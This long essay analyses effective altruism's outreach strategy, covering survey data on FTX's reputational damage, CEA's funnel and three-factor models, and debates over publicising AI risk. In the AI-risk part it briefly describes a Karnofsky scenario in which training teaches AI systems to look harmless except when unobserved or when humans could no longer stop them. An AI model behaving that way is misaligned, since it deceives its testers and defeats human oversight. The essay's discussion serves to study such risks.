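The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave EA far more bad publicity than the Wall Street headlines had. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promoted EA and was earning to give, so the scandal could have given the public a lasting belief in the worst version of the old stereotype.

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which compiled survey results in June 2023, found that about 99% of Americans who knew of EA did not mention FTX when asked about EA. Among 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. The writers guessed that earning to give and EA's perceived links with technology caused more negative reactions to EA than FTX did. One reader objected that the students had only been asked what EA meant and where they had heard of it. A student could have given a neutral definition while thinking much less of EA because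 of the scandal.

In the 2024 survey, reported in *Pulse 2024*, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained effective altruism. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of all respondents who did. These numbers are small, and the strict standard exaggerates FTX's importance because mentioning the scandal was enough to meet it.

By early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of people who knew of EA viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA about a point lower on average than those who hadn't (4.4 against 5.6 by the strict standard). FTX may not have caused the whole difference, since people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways. But the difference is consistent with bad impressions lasting more than two years in the minority who have them.

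Americans were slowly forgetting about FTX. The share who said they had heard of it fell from 19% to 16% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Cotton-Barratt had assumed for simplicity that people never lose awareness, though he acknowledged that they do. Forgetting limits lock-in, because someone who no longer remembers the scandal or the movement can learn about EA afresh.

The surveys also asked people who had never heard of EA to rate a short description of it. This comes close to measuring inclination as Cotton-Barratt defined it. In 2024, 64% were positive and 9% negative. In 2025, 57% were positive and 7% negative, with more people neutral. The small drop in positive ratings can't be the result of a bad first impression of EA, because these people had none. It suggests that attitudes towards the idea can change for reasons unrelated to the movement's publicity, which would make lock-in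 harder to detect.

### The people who knew EA best

FTX's collapse did the clearest damage among EAs themselves. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that members' satisfaction with the movement fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and that over 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% gave a higher one.

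One commenter guessed that the effect would be negligible in two years, but after one year it had not begun to fade. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported average satisfaction of 6.77 in a survey from around the end of 2023, slightly below the 6.99 recorded just after the collapse. Other disappointments during the year may have contributed to the decline. People who left the movement in disgust were less likely to answer, so the true decline may have been larger.

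These members presumably had good first impressions of EA, since they joined, but many revised them within weeks when they learned something important. Moss had left open how far committed EAs are locked in to their early views, and this is some evidence that they can change their minds quickly. It also means that in-depth engagement can't protect a movement's reputation among its members if its leaders give them good reasons to think worse of it.

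## A few committed people or many who have heard the idea

The committed members who lost trust after FTX's collapse were the people CEA had spent years trying to recruit. CEA assumed that one such person does far more good than someone who has only heard of EA. In his essay on translation, Todd suggested that a highly engaged person might give 20% of her income where a casual supporter gives 2%, and that her efforts might also be ten times as effective. She would then do as much good as a hundred casual supporters.

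Todd meant both factors of ten as illustrations, and the ratio leaves out the work of recruiting the committed supporter. If recruiting her takes a hundred times as much work, the advantage disappears. But his casual supporter already gives 2% of her income, while most people who have only seen a headline about EA give nothing as a result, so the real gap may be wider. He also gave the more concrete example of a local group, where a second dedicated volunteer can decide whether the group survives, but hundreds of people who attend its events and never help cannot.

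### Resources, dedication and realization

CEA's *A three-factor model of community building* contains a fuller version of the argument. CEA treated the good a person does as the product of three factors:

good done = resources × dedication × realization

Resources are a person's money, skills and contacts. Dedication is the share of these she devotes to helping others, and realization is how much good each unit she devotes does. If someone earns $50,000 a year and gives 10% to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for every $1,000, her donations provide five years of healthy life annually.

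The equation is true by definition, but the claim that each factor varies more than tenfold, even within EA, needs evidence. Some members gave less than 5% of their time or money and others more than 50%, and the best global health programmes appeared tens of times more effective than the average one. The evidence on skill was thinner. EA organisations would pay two to seven times as much for a senior employee as for a junior one, and CEA reached tenfold by including people those organisations would not hire at all. It concluded that some people probably do at least a thousand times as much good as others, provided that being high on one factor doesn't make a person low on another.

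Even with a gap that large, the people at the top don't necessarily do nearly all the good. Suppose, for example, that the factors are independent and that, on each factor, a tenth of people score 10 and everyone else scores 1.

| Factors on which a person scores 10 | Share of people | Share of all the good done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 11% |
| One | 24.3% | 35% |
| Two | 2.7% | 39% |
| All three | 0.1% | 15% |

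Fewer than 3% of people do more than half the good, much as CEA would expect. But the rest still do 46% of it, so an organisation that ignores them gives up a lot of good.

CEA had another reason to concentrate on a few people. The factors multiply, so improving one adds more when a person already scores highly on the others. Persuading a donor to pick a charity twice as good adds ten times as much if she gives $50,000 a year as if she gives $5,000. But CEA acknowledged that people who already score highly are probably harder to improve. It also worried that if it published the model, members would use it to justify excluding others.

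*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law*, a post on the movement's forum, rejects this way of counting impact. A power law is a distribution in which a few cases make up most of the total. The post calls it misleading to treat most outcomes as the work of one person or organisation. If a researcher's success depends on the colleague who hired her and the donor who paid her, all three can get credit for the same achievement under the model. An organisation choosing whom to invite to a conference can tolerate some double counting, but it should not treat the thousandfold figure as a measurement.

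Realization can also be negative. CEA's example was spreading concern about artificial intelligence in a sensationalist way, which may make the concern less credible. Because the model multiplies its three factors, a dedicated and talented person who misunderstands an idea can do more damage than someone who does little with it. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has a strong reason to care how accurately the most committed people understand EA, and a weaker reason to care how accurately everyone else does.

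The effort of coordinating, which Cotton-Barratt mentioned in his 2017 foreword, can rise quickly as a movement grows. A community of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 1,000 contains 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Nobody needs to talk to everybody, so the effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs. It also falls mainly on people who work together, while a million donors who follow a charity evaluator's list hardly need to coordinate at all.

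### The funnel

CEA took its plan for finding committed people from marketing. In a sales funnel, many people notice a product, some of them read about it, and fewer buy it. In CEA's *The funnel model*, the buyers are people who become deeply engaged in the community. CEA's priority was to move "contributors" into the "core", because it believed that many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on the most pressing problems but lacked the skills or the network. Its advice for local groups, *A model of an EA group*, likewise treats getting a few people all the way through the funnel as more important than moving everyone to the next stage.

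Suppose 1,000 people hear of EA, a tenth of them explore it, a fifth of those start to contribute, and half of the contributors join the core. That makes ten core members, and doubling any one of the rates, or the number of people who hear of EA, would make twenty. The best stage to work on is therefore the one where doubling is easiest, which isn't necessarily at the narrow end of the funnel. CEA made a similar point about businesses, saying that a company with an easy payment page and no visitors should look for visitors. In 2018 it judged that its own bottleneck was near the bottom, but that judgment could go out of date.

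CEA also saw that members of a community, unlike most customers, influence each other. It wanted people at every stage to understand EA accurately because they would be explaining it to others.

In *Community vs network*, Nash (2019) questioned the emphasis on the core. The many people loosely connected to EA might do more good in total than the few at its centre. Organisers could help them with advice and introductions, through groups built around a career or a cause. Even if Todd's ratio is right, loosely connected people could do more good in total as long as they outnumber committed people by more than a hundred to one.

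### Harvard's doubts about introductions

In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, O'Keefe used these models to plan for a student group that covered every Harvard school except the undergraduate college. As its president, he expected most of the group's value to come from "Core EAs", who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when they choose a career.

He wanted to move away from the introductory talk that usually opened the year. Citing Vaughan, he worried that such events were low in fidelity and could harm the group's reputation. A talk that covered every important idea could not cover any in depth and would probably overwhelm newcomers.

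His alternative came from Ales Flidr and James Aung, who had written up lessons from running groups at Harvard and Oxford. They suggested giving people a taste of EA, and judging an event by whether people left knowing if EA might interest them. Many of Oxford's speaker events had failed this test. The next step was a one-to-one conversation, in which the organiser could answer the newcomer's questions, make friends with her and see whether she was reliable enough to turn up. Flidr and Aung compared other uses of their time with these conversations, so a project that took seven hours had to be worth at least seven of them.

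They thought organisers should use the hour to find out what interests the student, then send a few links, rather than teach. An organiser can't explain the ideas as well as a good article or podcast episode, they said. Unlike Vaughan, they valued the conversation mainly as a way of choosing the right material to send.

O'Keefe's plan was less radical than his criticism. He still thought introductory talks and student fairs were worthwhile, and admitted he had no clear idea what the new kind of outreach would look like. Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, thought the plan risked turning EA into "a secret society". In her experience, the Harvard groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public while also looking after their core organisers. O'Keefe largely agreed, but thought public work was less valuable than developing Core EAs. He also wanted less work on donation pledges, though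 he noted that he had reached the core himself through pledges for global poverty.

### Fellowships and what came of them

Student groups have since done much of their teaching through introductory fellowships, which are reading and discussion courses that typically last about eight weeks. Students all read the same texts and can ask about them at weekly meetings. CEA (2021) made university groups a particular focus of its support and said it was less concerned with identifying exceptional individuals than it had been before 2018.

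The best available outcome figures come from CEA's report on its growth in 2025. They cover a pilot programme at selected universities that CEA considers rich in talent, and a larger set of groups that receive more scalable support.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot universities: people at introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot universities: fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 | +108% |
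| Pilot universities: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| Other groups: people at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Other groups: fellowship graduates | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Other groups: highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

(CEA puts the rise in highly engaged members at the pilot universities at 233%, but 84 is 233% *of* 36.)

Between 2024 and 2025, the audience for introductory events at the pilot universities tripled and the number of highly engaged members more than doubled, so the number of highly engaged members per 100 people at an introductory event fell from about 18 to 13. If the bigger audience produced the additional members, the introductory events were worth holding even at the lower rate, despite O'Keefe's doubts. But CEA also revived several groups at these universities, including Stanford's, which could have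 raised both numbers. The figures also don't track individual students, so someone who became highly engaged in 2025 may have attended her first event years earlier. They also don't show what the students would have done without a group.

### Ten recruits from a broadcast or a course

Suppose a radio broadcast reaches 100,000 people and ten become committed members, and a course for 100 students also produces ten. These numbers are invented.

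| | Broadcast | Course |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 100 |
| Committed members gained | 10 | 10 |
| Conversion rate | 0.01% | 10% |
| Cost | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost per committed member | $500 | $3,000 |
| People reached who don't commit | 99,990 | 90 |

The course converts people at a thousand times the broadcast's rate, but each adds ten members to the movement, and the broadcast is much cheaper. The choice then depends on what happens to the people who don't become members. If 1% of the listeners become casual supporters, those 1,000 people are worth another ten committed members by Todd's ratio, which doubles the broadcast's value.

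If the broadcast instead puts off ten people who would otherwise have become committed, that loss cancels the ten it gained. Ten people is one listener in 10,000, and a survey of 5,000 listeners would probably include none of them. So a harm too small to measure can reverse the answer, which helps explain why people who agree about the facts still disagree about using the media.

This harm is limited, though, because a broadcast can only lose people who would otherwise have joined. The forum post that called for an enormous movement estimated that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced EA in 2022. Even if they all lived in one country of 300 million, they would make up only about three in every 100,000 residents. A random audience would therefore contain too few future members to offset the ten recruits. The loss could be larger if listeners resemble EAs more than the general public does,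 as readers of a serious newspaper may, or if people who dislike the broadcast turn others against EA.

The course's students applied for it, so some of them were already on their way into the movement. If six of the ten would have become committed anyway, the course added four people, at $7,500 each.

Real conversion rates differ about as sharply as the example suggests. MacAskill's *Quartz* article sent about 9,000 readers to Giving What We Can, and at most three of them (0.03%) are known to have joined because of it. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, 8% of attendees at its 2025 EA conference in New York took a full or trial pledge during the event. But they had applied to be there, and many had probably been considering a pledge for some time.

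Publicity can also bring people into courses. In a comment on CEA's growth report, James Herbert wrote that EA Netherlands' introductory programme cost about €149 for each of the 87 people who completed it, counting teaching and direct advertising, or about €471 with general publicity included. He argued that if the second figure stays level or falls as the group does more publicity, the publicity is making recruitment more efficient. This is a practical way to test part of the disagreement, though it wouldn't count people the publicity had put off.

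### How members first heard of EA

In surveys of the movement's members, personal contact seems to be the most common way of first hearing about EA, though the ranking has varied over the years. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% said they had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 13.5% through 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* put 80,000 Hours slightly ahead of personal contacts, by 17% to 15%, among people who had joined in 2018 and 2019. Among those who joined in 2020, Rethink Priorities found that 17.1% had first heard of EA from personal contacts, 16.5% through 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from podcasts.

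How people first hear of EA makes some difference to their engagement, but not much. In 2019, highly engaged members were about as likely as other members to have heard of EA through any given source, except that they were significantly more likely to have heard of it through a personal contact or local group. Supporters of depth would predict this, but people also presumably tell the friends who are most likely to be interested. And if attending a local group counts as engagement in a survey, people who found EA through one are more likely to be classed as highly engaged.

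A high share of personal referrals doesn't show that the media was unnecessary either, because the friend had to hear of EA from somewhere. Suppose the media brings in 100 people, and every two members recruit one friend between them. The first 100 recruit 50 friends, who recruit 25 more at the same rate, and so on, for a total of 200 people. In a survey, half of them would say they came through a friend, but none of the 200 would have joined without the media.

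The same reasoning applies if the first 100 come from books or lectures, so the reasoning doesn't prove that newspapers matter. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask each member how the person who told them about effective altruism had heard of it. A survey of members would still miss everyone who read an article, disliked it and never joined.

### Growth again

In 2024, CEA deliberately gave growth low priority while it hired staff and cut its spending. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 made growth the main aim and improving EA's "brand" the second. CEA also planned to communicate more with people outside the movement. It reasoned that public feeling about EA could hardly be "set in stone", since surveys showed that few people knew about it.

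CEA reported in February 2026 that engagement with its programmes had grown by 20–25% at every level, against targets of 7.5–10%. Anyone who qualifies for a higher level also counts towards the levels below it.

| Level of engagement | 2024 | 2025 | Largest reported source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | People viewing three or more pages of the EA website (+9,208) |
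| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | People clicking on three or more listings on an opportunities board (+769) |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | EA Global attendees (+649) |
| Making significant contributions | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | Earlier participants finding high-impact jobs |

The growth came from both light and deep contact. Attendance at EA Summits, in-person events for newcomers, rose from 409 to 1,095 as CEA increased the number of summits from three to nine, and the audience for online events more than doubled. The movement's forum, where members read and write long posts, hardly grew. Attendance at regional EAGx conferences rose by 13% based on the attendance counts, though CEA reports 20%.

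EA Global grew by 28% without lowering its admission standard, and attendees were more satisfied than the year before. Two of the most successful changes were moving its US east coast conference to New York and sending more emails encouraging people to apply. Ordinary marketing therefore helped an event that conveys ideas in depth reach more people, so organizers don't always have to choose between depth and reach.

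The job figures can't show which kind of contact worked. CEA counted anyone who had used its programmes in the previous three years and, according to public LinkedIn data, now held a job it considered high-impact. Clicking one link in a newsletter counted as using a programme. About 30% of the growth came from people who already had such jobs when they first engaged with CEA. The data stopped in November, so the 20% figure for the full year is an extrapolation. CEA said it was not claiming to have caused these careers. When a commenter asked about CEA's effect on careers and donations, an employee replied that he had joined the month before to work on this and was still learning.

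The results also provide little evidence about mass media, because CEA had barely used it. The communications team began 2025 with one full-time employee, aimed for seven and ended with three. CEA thought it unlikely that its work had measurably changed what the public knew or felt about EA. Engagement had been falling for two years before 2025, so some of the growth may have been a recovery from the FTX collapse that would have happened anyway.

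The new strategy relaxes the fidelity model without abandoning it. CEA promises not to "dilute EA ideas" to attract more people, and held back from advertising its opportunities board because it wasn't satisfied with the service. It works with journalists to make their descriptions of EA more accurate, whereas the 2017 policy was mostly to avoid them. For 2026 it wants 10% more people at each of the four levels in the table, and 15% more in a new category of people who have only heard of EA. It also plans to pitch stories to the media and is looking for "breakthrough media moments". CEA expected Netflix to release a series about FTX that year, which may create such a moment without CEA seeking it.

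CEA checks for a loss of quality using measures such as satisfaction scores and the actions people report taking after a conference. These would show whether newcomers enjoyed an event and did something afterwards, but not whether they understood the ideas.

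## How the argument was applied to AI risk

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) cared whether newcomers understood its ideas partly because it hoped some of them would work on AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. In its 2018 strategy, CEA described AI risk as probably the most significant of the known existential risks, which are threats of extinction or of drastic, permanent damage to humanity's future. It also hoped that AI could help to solve the others.

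### What CEA wanted from its members

Nobody knew when AI would match human intelligence in all areas, so CEA considered two scenarios. If this was less than ten years away, which CEA thought unlikely, the most useful resources would be talented strategists, policymakers and technical researchers, along with connections to the most influential people in the field. If it was further off, there would be time to build a community of capable people who could move to whichever problem turned out to matter most. Vague public worry about AI would be of little use in either scenario. CEA thought its own strengths were better suited to the slower one.

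The strategy also explains why these people would need a thorough understanding of "a set of complex ideas". AI strategy, the study of how society should handle advanced AI, had no established research methods, and many of the jobs had no set duties, so people working in the field would have to judge for themselves what was worth doing. CEA cited Vaughan on how easily complex ideas become distorted, and recommended care over which ideas to share as well as how to share them. It also mentioned the advantages of living in an EA hub such as Berkeley, where people regularly meet others who know the subject.

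This is the clearest documented link between the fidelity model and AI risk, but it is narrow. CEA feared that people would distort effective altruism's message, not the message about AI risk. The strategy did not say that the public should hear less about AI, and it recommended a TED talk and a blog post by the writer Tim Urban, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to readers who wanted to learn about AI risk.

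Vaughan's article is mostly about what people believe and repeat, but in AI, CEA was already worried about what poorly informed enthusiasts might do as well. Acting on a misunderstanding, they could start projects that caused harm directly, or take up a space that somebody else would have used better.

### A book for Chinese readers

*Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people actually want. Someone posted a question on the discussion site LessWrong titled *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible*, saying that China seemed serious about investing heavily in AI and asking what was preventing a translation. One answer quoted Todd's warnings about lock-in and said that the arguments against low-fidelity communication apply "just as strongly to EA-style AI safety".

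That sentence extends the fidelity argument to AI safety more explicitly than anything in CEA's strategy. But the person answering didn't oppose the translation, because Todd had made an exception for books, academic articles and podcasts aimed at a niche audience. A Chinese publisher would normally buy the rights and hire a translator, and someone in the discussion wondered whether offering to buy 1,000 copies and give them away might persuade one to do so.

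Another exchange was about whether Chinese developers should learn about alignment at all. One person objected that any AI those developers created would have their values. Someone replied that nobody should assume they could make an AI follow their values, because that was the unsolved problem, and that the book might convince the developers that an AI its makers can't control is a new enemy, and no more useful to a military power than a bridge that might fall down.

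This argument works only if readers take in the part about control. A general who learned from the book only that AI would be immensely powerful might want to build it sooner.

The Chinese edition did appear, and according to *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, the scientist Huang Tiejun and the chair of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of China's leading AI labs, endorsed it. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* links this translation, and one of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to a growing group of people working on China and global priorities, but still advises against "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach" in the country. The endorsements suggest that a long text had reached people with influence over Chinese AI research, though they don't prove that anyone understood it.

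### Other reasons for caution

Much of the early caution about publicising AI risk had motives other than fidelity, and some of it predated Vaughan's article. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make the subject a major priority. He believed that attempts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage that lacked nuance.

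Vaughan described the same loss a year later, but Karnofsky feared different consequences. He worried that governments might regulate AI too early, which would slow down systems he thought did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. This would have hurt his plans, since one of his main aims was to get more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the problem.

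Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with researchers to learn their views, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. Its staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of the press coverage, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

Karnofsky also saw a problem with paying people to study how AI might be misused, because they would have an incentive to draw as much attention as possible to their subject. Still, he was open to funding public analysis of regulation. AI risk had already received enough attention that governments might act prematurely, so he thought credible experts could improve the debate even if they only argued against regulating for the foreseeable future.

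Robert Wiblin gave two other reasons in his guide to the problem, written for 80,000 Hours in about 2017. Sensationalist advocacy, or advocacy by people without the necessary technical understanding, could make the issue seem less credible. Promoting the idea that AI would give a country an advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Wiblin nevertheless listed publicising the cause among the best ways to help, and credited people without technical skills with helping to expand the field's funding. He advised readers to study the subject thoroughly and present it soberly and accurately.

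Wiblin's point about arms races closely resembles the fidelity argument: in both, a true statement does harm when it loses its context. He had been CEA's executive director, so he may well have known Vaughan's thinking, but this is an inference, and he could easily have seen the danger for himself.

A blogger who had asked whether the field should try public outreach summarised the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The predominant view was that only research was useful at that stage, and that even outreach to elites should wait. The reasons had little to do with nuance:

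- Nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was no policy to ask for.
- Regulation might hold back ethical developers and leave the field to bad ones.
- Nearly all the problems were in the future, so working on them was like working on climate change in 1900.

On this view, readers could have done nothing about AI risk even if every newspaper had explained it perfectly. The blogger wasn't persuaded that outreach would be harmful. The main developers could already have coordinated more, for example, and friendly, careful outreach doesn't have to polarise people. The benefits of outreach might also outweigh the harm from some poor explanations.

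These reasons could stop applying. For example, there would be something to ask for once someone had a workable law to propose. The objection that newspapers lose nuance would remain.

People also worried about acting alone. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a description of careers in the field, warns that it is easy to make things worse by accident and refers to the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning people can each publish something, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to do it, even if all the others hold back. The remedy is to consult colleagues before publishing. A better channel wouldn't help, because publishing even a perfectly accurate article can be a mistake. CEA's strategy also cited the curse, in connection with sensitive information, so CEA's caution had more than one source too.

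Only CEA's use of Vaughan's article is clearly documented. The LessWrong answer borrowed both the language of fidelity and Todd's arguments. Karnofsky's 2016 essay can't have been based on Vaughan's article, though he and Vaughan may have drawn on similar conversations in the EA community.

### The friend who joins the race

In January 2023 Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He was now encouraging people to talk about AI risk, but he began with a story about how doing so could go badly.

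You want to persuade a friend to care about AI risk. You plan to tell her that AI could become extremely powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. You start with the power, because it is easier to understand and because she won't care about the danger unless she believes AI could be that powerful. You convince her, but before you can explain the danger, she leaves to help people or countries she likes build powerful AI before anyone else.

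Karnofsky described the friend as adopting a "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI first. People who think this way often favour faster development and a more adversarial foreign policy. The "caution" frame focuses on the possibility that everyone loses, because AI systems form dangerous goals of their own or because people race to seize power. Its adherents tend to want cooperation between countries, safety standards and less haste. Karnofsky thought both frames had some merit, but feared that people would overrate competition by default. He was especially worried about national security officials, whose culture he thought was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries.

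He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give specific examples. Like the early evidence on earning to give, this is testimony from someone well placed to notice the problem, and readers can't check it.

The story takes place in a conversation between friends, the kind of channel Vaughan rated most highly. There is plenty of room for context and the friend can ask whatever she likes, but she still goes wrong because she acts on the first half of the argument before absorbing the second. Vaughan's components don't cover the order in which a speaker makes her points. A long conversation that starts with AI's power and stops too soon could do more harm than a short message that starts with AI's danger.

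### Messages that are risky alone

Karnofsky had misgivings about two kinds of message when people spread them in isolation. One is that AI will be very important, perhaps soon. The other is that AI is dangerous, either with no explanation of how or with a focus on the risks that are easiest to understand. Because "dangerous" also suggests "powerful", this warning can encourage a race to develop AI.

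People who have heard only a vague warning may also stop worrying too early. Karnofsky imagined a scenario in which AI systems cause some alarming incidents, and better training then makes the incidents rarer. People decide that the safety problem has been solved, but the training has taught the systems to appear harmless except when nobody would notice or when humans could no longer stop them. The improvement would reassure someone who had learned only that AI causes alarming incidents, while someone who knew why an AI system might deceive its testers would want to know what the tests could show.

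He therefore wanted people to hear more specific messages:

- Misaligned AI could threaten all humans, including the people who build it.
- AI systems could behave deceptively, so apparent evidence of safety might be misleading.
- AI projects should have to demonstrate that powerful systems are safe before deploying them.
- Alignment research is good for society.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways and put humanity's interests before profit.
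- The world isn't ready for what advanced AI could bring.

He wanted people not only to agree with these but to be able to "maintain a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth". He rejected slogans on both sides, such as "AI is the biggest deal ever!" and "AI development should be illegal!", and thought the uncontroversial claim that "AI systems could harm society" left out crucial details.

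This test is more useful than Vaughan's components in one respect, because it measures what the listener has understood. An organiser could use it by asking people who have finished a course to answer a sceptic's questions.

It also requires more than the friend in the story needed. To see why racing might be a bad idea, she only had to learn that AI could harm the people who built it. Films have made this idea familiar to millions, and Karnofsky himself mentions HAL 9000, Skynet and *The Matrix*. He thinks the trouble is that people balk at anything that sounds like science fiction. If so, a speaker may need credibility more than time, and a respected scientist might achieve a lot in two sentences. But people would still need a longer explanation to see through misleading evidence of safety.

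Karnofsky considered but rejected the argument that raising awareness of AI's dangers had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. Without those efforts, he pictured a world with almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. Such a world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thought it would be worse off on balance. He also hoped that a bit more awareness could snowball, since many people found the subject too weird to discuss until somebody else did so sensibly.

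He addressed the essay to anyone who was good at communicating with some audience, including journalists, novelists and people who make TikTok videos. He generally preferred repeated contact with people who already trusted the speaker to "viral blasts", but was happy for someone to go viral if she could get subtle ideas across that way.

Holden Karnofsky had been more careful with his own series of essays on AI, *The Most Important Century*. He explained in a footnote that he had chosen a title about a century because he expected it to be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He discussed the problem of misaligned AI before how soon transformative AI might arrive, and ended the series with a warning against being too keen to act. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the ideas in more depth.

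CEA's press policy had followed much the same reasoning, though this doesn't show that one came from the other. Karnofsky was prominent in the same movement and may have known the fidelity model, but he mentions neither the model nor Vaughan on Cold Takes, and he had been worrying about media coverage of AI since at least 2016.

### Weaker, different and opposite

Vaughan worried that people would end up with a weaker version of EA, or with something "similar to effective altruism, but different". Karnofsky's friend fits neither case, because she has learned something true and concluded that she should do the reverse of what the speaker wanted.

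| What the listener takes away | Example from EA | Example from AI risk | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker idea | Any respectable charity is "high impact" | AI could harm society in some way | Agree, and change very little |
| A different idea | Earn as much as possible and give it away | Machines will come to hate us | Reject the idea, or work on the wrong problem |
| A reason for the opposite action | None in Vaughan's article | AI will be immensely powerful, so our side must have it first | Make the danger worse |

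The differences affect how much a wide audience matters. If a message only becomes weaker, most people who hear it do no harm, and a few may go on to learn more. If it prompts the opposite of the intended action, the harm depends on who is listening. An investor or a defence minister who hears that AI will decide the balance of power can act on it, while a retired teacher can't do much. A well-informed briefing for officials that spends too long on what a rival country might achieve would therefore be more worrying than a poster on a bus.

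In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy distinguished misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what we want, from strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will react to the rise of AI. A speaker can explain misalignment flawlessly and still increase strategic risk if the wrong part of the talk impresses the audience.

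It is difficult to say how bad this would be. Wiblin's guide put spending on AI safety at about $9 million for 2017, and spending on making AI more powerful at over 100 times as much. If a newspaper article attracted an extra $1 million to each, safety spending would rise by 11% and spending on development by about 0.1%. On those figures, the article looks worthwhile even though it brought the same amount of money to both.

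The comparison fails if a single new competitor makes all the others hurry. Karnofsky's 2016 essay contains a possible example. Elon Musk had provided most of the money for a research programme on making AI robust and beneficial at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. By 2016 he was concentrating on OpenAI and its efforts to reduce potential risks from AI. OpenAI later became a leading developer of powerful AI systems.

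If warnings about AI led Musk to OpenAI, which the essay doesn't claim, it is hard to blame a lack of context, because he was already paying for safety research. Someone can understand the case for caution well and still decide that the safest course is to build AI before less careful people do. A fuller explanation would help Karnofsky's friend, who never heard about the danger, but it wouldn't necessarily change the mind of someone who knows about it and trusts herself to handle it better than her rivals.

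### Recruiting researchers and passing laws

The early arguments for caution came largely from people who wanted to recruit experts. According to Wiblin's guide, fewer than 100 people were working directly on AI safety. The description of policy careers says that, until recently, people who entered the field as researchers almost always became one of the top 30 or so quickly. A book that produced 50 capable researchers would therefore have been a great success, even if hardly anybody else read it. Recruits who misunderstood the problem could waste years on the wrong research, so the subject was worth explaining to them at length.

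A campaign for a law needs far more people but requires much less of each. Suppose a bill would require companies to show that their most powerful AI systems are safe before releasing them. To reasonably support it, a voter needs to know roughly what it requires and why, and to trust that someone competent has checked the details. She doesn't need to know how training might produce a deceptive system, just as a donor can follow GiveWell's recommendations without reading the research behind them.

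Karnofsky comes close to accepting this in Cold Takes. He thought it was not too early to tell people that AI projects should have to demonstrate safety before releasing potentially dangerous systems. That message is short enough for a listener to repeat from memory without losing much. It also contains a request, which makes it harder to mistake for a reason to race. His general test, whether someone could defend her position in a detailed exchange, seems too strict here because few voters could pass it on any subject.

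Cotton-Barratt's bell curve also suggests that a small fall in public opinion would hurt the recruitment of researchers much more than a campaign for a law. If publicity annoys everyone slightly and lowers opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, the movement in his example loses about a third of its potential members. If half the public supported a law before the same fall, about 46% would support it afterwards, though losing four points could still decide a close vote.

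Campaigners still need some people who understand the issue in depth, because someone has to draft the bill, answer the companies' objections and notice if an amendment has made it useless. Shallow support can also shift to other policies or fade. A voter who has learned only that AI is powerful and dangerous may like the safety bill, but may equally like a plan to spend billions on beating a rival country at AI. If she supports the bill because of a few frightening incidents, she may lose interest when the incidents stop, as Karnofsky feared.

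The two audiences also overlap, because AI researchers read newspapers. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that talk of regulation would make these researchers hostile to the whole subject. He had little reason to take that risk, since he thought regulating AI at the time would probably be unhelpful or worse. Someone campaigning for a law has to take that risk, and may annoy some of the people AI safety organisations would like to hire.

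## What short messages about AI risk convey

A campaign that needs millions of voters to understand a little about AI risk has good reason to use short messages. Its supporters can accept everything Vaughan wrote about earning to give and still argue that AI risk is easier to explain. Earning to give is bad advice without its conditions, but the central claim about AI fits in a sentence: companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, and nobody knows how to control such machines.

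### Blunt messages

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares shortened the claim further in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that spent years on technical alignment research. The title includes the point that Karnofsky's friend was missing when she joined the race, which is that the winners would die too. It gives no reasons, so someone who hears only the title has to take it on trust, but she can repeat it to a friend word for word.

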